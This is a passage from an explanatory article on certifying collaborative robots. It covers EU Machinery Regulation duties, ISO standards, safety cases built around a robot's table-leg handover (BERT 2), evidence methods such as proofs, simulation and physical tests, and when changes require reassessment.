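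Contact limits for healthy workers are a poor guide to what a frail person can tolerate when a robot dresses them. An emergency stop halfway through dressing can also hurt the user. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to work "without creating additional risks", and allows manufacturers to omit them where they would not reduce the risk.

Humanoid robots have a similar problem, because one that loses power while standing may fall on somebody. ISO 10218-2 excludes hazards from the mobility of arms on mobile platforms. In a reader's comment under The Robot Report's article, Akshay Chalana argues that the standard can still cover a humanoid in a factory, except for those hazards. This is a reasonable reading of the definition he quotes, but it leaves out falling, the hazard that most distinguishes a humanoid from a bolted-down arm. ISO has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial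 robots that must actively keep their balance.

The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn or fall. The maker of a humanoid robot has to meet that requirement even without a suitable standard, and needs evidence from physical push and fall tests as well as from simulation.

### Where formal proof and simulation count

The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. It does not prescribe a method, so a manufacturer could use model checking, a proof about the code, or tests as evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, lists formal proof among its recommended techniques for software with demanding safety requirements.

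ISO/PAS 5672 consists of physical tests, so neither proof nor simulation can replace its contact measurements. Simulation can help testers choose where to place the instrument, but it only predicts the force.

Engineers mostly calculate the reliability of the hardware behind safety functions. Industrial standards express this reliability in performance levels. One common level, d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. To demonstrate this by observation alone, a factory would need about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years with one robot running day and night. Engineers instead combine failure data for each component with the layout of the circuit, such as two channels that check each other. This calculation does not cover programming mistakes, such as the missing timeout code that crashed BERT 2's program in simulation.

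The Omnibus also allows EU countries to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI for machinery, provided they adopt a framework of safeguards and notify the Commission. These tests could supply evidence about people that proofs and laboratory measurements do not.

### A safety case for the handover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers break its main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test, and they record the conditions and remaining doubts. An integrator could build a safety case from the risk assessment and test results that the Machinery Regulation already requires.

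For the handover, the main claim could be that handing over table legs at this station causes less than one injury needing medical treatment in ten years. At 400 handovers a day and 250 working days a year, this limit equals one injury per million handovers.

The claim holds only under stated conditions of use. The workers are trained adults in safety shoes, one person works at the station at a time, the legs weigh one kilogram and have rounded edges, and nobody changes the software without a new assessment.

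| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The arm cannot injure a worker by contact | Force and pressure measurements at every likely contact point | The hazard analysis may have missed a point |
| The program opens the hand only when all three sensor checks succeed | Model checking, and tests that compare the code with the model | The sensors may be wrong |
| The sensors do not mistake an unready worker for a ready one | Tests in which people or a machine bump, touch and tug the leg | Real workers may touch it in other ways |
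| A dropped leg does not injure anyone | Drop tests and the layout of the station | A worker may lean under the leg |
| A crash leaves the robot in a safe state | Deliberate timeouts and power cuts during each stage | Some faults may not be on the list |
| The conditions of use remain true | Logs, samples of video, records of training | People may change their behaviour between checks |

An assessor should reject this case based on the published evidence on BERT 2. None of the eight requirements that Webster and colleagues checked concerned contact force, and no trial included a worker who was not ready. It is also unclear whether the robot would keep hold of the leg after a crash.

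The case also shows which improvement matters most. BERT 2 dropped three of 100 legs while picking them up and carrying them alone. At that rate, it would drop 12 a day and 30,000 in ten years, of which at most one could cause an injury. Reducing that rate a hundredfold would still leave 300 drops in ten years.

Making the drops harmless is easier. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to design the hazard out first, then add protective measures, and only then warn the user. A one-kilogram leg that falls a metre lands with about 10 joules of energy. If the robot carries the leg five centimetres above a bench, a dropped leg hits the bench with about half a joule. The integrator would still have to check that nobody's fingers can be under it.

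Without such a bench, the sub-claim about unready workers would be hard to support. Suppose workers are unready in one handover out of 50, or 2,000 handovers a year. To show with 95% confidence that the robot wrongly lets go in no more than one of these a year, engineers need about 6,000 independent tests without a failure. Volunteers could hardly do that many, but a machine could bump the leg thousands of times. A few hundred trials with people would then show whether the machine's bumps resemble those people make.

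### Matching claims with methods

No single method supports every sub-claim. The table matches the main kinds of claim with the evidence best able to support them.

| Kind of claim | Best main evidence | Useful addition | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact injury | Physical measurement of force, pressure and stopping distance | Simulation to find the worst contact points | A formal model without distances or speeds |
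| Decision logic | Model checking or complete testing, with a check that the code matches | Simulation of the real program | A small number of successful trials |
| Rare software faults | Proofs about the code, deliberate faults, very many automated tests | Logs from many robots running the same version | Trials with people |
| Human error | Hazard analysis, then trials that provoke the error safely | Models that let the person do anything physically possible | Trials with cooperative experts |
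| Performance in use | Trials with typical users, then logs checked against video | A simulator tuned to those users | A proof that the robot meets its specification |

The evidence on human error is the least satisfactory in the table. Engineers can test whether the robot copes with errors they have anticipated, and can count errors in service, but neither method gives a reliable error rate before deployment. A safety case should therefore depend as little as possible on errors being rare. Combining several methods does not make an assumption about people more reliable if all the methods share it.

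### Fixed limits or an argument for each case

People who work on robot safety disagree about how far fixed limits can replace a safety argument specific to each installation. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the group revising ISO 10218, told The Robot Report that the more explicit requirements make it easier for companies to install robots with confidence. Both a small firm and an inspector who distrusts it can measure a force or pressure and compare it with a number. If the limit is 190 newtons per square centimetre and the reading is 240, the installation exceeds the limit regardless of what the firm argues.

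The introduction to Part 2 also contains the best argument against fixed limits. Robot applications vary so much that the committee could not list every significant hazard, and the sources of hazards are often unique to one application. A fixed limit covers only hazards that someone foresaw when it was set. Nearly eight years pass between the start of a revision and its publication, so some robots will be newer than the rules that apply to them.

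A safety case, which argues that a particular system is safe, can cover any hazard, including dropped parts and bored workers, but the people who write it usually want it to succeed. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, yet it caught fire in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, had undermined work on the safety case. People could easily make the same mistake about a robot after a month of faultless handovers.

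EU law combines the two approaches, though it makes departing from standards more expensive for some products. The maker of a sensor that detects people may assess it without a notified body only if the maker follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. This rule is sensible for familiar devices. For a new kind of teamwork, where standards are missing or incomplete, certification has to rely more on the argument, and an independent assessor is worth the cost.

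Both approaches leave much of the teamwork unproved. Force limits do not govern when the robot lets go of the leg. A safety case can cover that, but it usually treats the worker's training and attention as conditions of use. If those conditions are not met, the argument does not apply to the actual installation, even if it is sound. Safety law concerns injury, so neither approach normally requires proof that the team does the job well, and BERT 2 could pass with a success rate of 60% if its failures hurt nobody.

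### When the robot, the task or the staff change

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine at work takes on the maker's duties and has to assess it again. A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes extra protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures for stability or mechanical strength.

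The definition of a substantial modification covers both physical and digital changes, so a software update can qualify. But many changes that weaken a safety case do not meet the definition. Suppose the factory makes BERT 2 let go of the leg at a lighter pull, so a bump is more likely to make the robot drop it. If the factory addresses this risk by putting a bench under the leg instead of adding a new protective device, the change may not legally count as substantial, even though it invalidates the tests with unready workers.

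Updates that the maker planned do not count either. The regulation deals with these in advance by requiring the maker's original risk assessment to cover hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The maker must also prevent changes to settings that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A log of safety software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload, helps authorities establish which version was running when an accident happened.

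InMotion's guide reports that ISO 10218-2 requires a schedule for periodic reassessment and a list of changes that trigger an immediate one. The guide lists new programs, tools, loads and layouts as typical triggers, but not new staff. Hiring beginners also does not count as modifying the machine under EU law. The employer therefore has to notice when new staff mean that a condition of the safety case no longer holds.

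Engineers can keep the work manageable by recording which evidence depends on which condition:

| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| The robot reacts to a lighter pull | Tests with unready workers, bump tests, success rate |
| The arm moves faster or the leg has a sharper edge | Contact measurements, stopping distance |
| The maker updates the planning software | Proofs, simulated tests, deliberate faults |
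| The factory hires beginners or issues thick gloves | Trials or observation with those workers |
| The manager raises the hourly quota | Observation of shortcuts, fatigue and near misses |

Proofs and simulated tests are the easiest evidence to repeat after a change. Repeating only these may be enough if the planning software changes but speeds, forces and timing do not. If workers start wearing thick gloves, however, repeating them is useless because the program, the formal model and the simulated hand stay the same.
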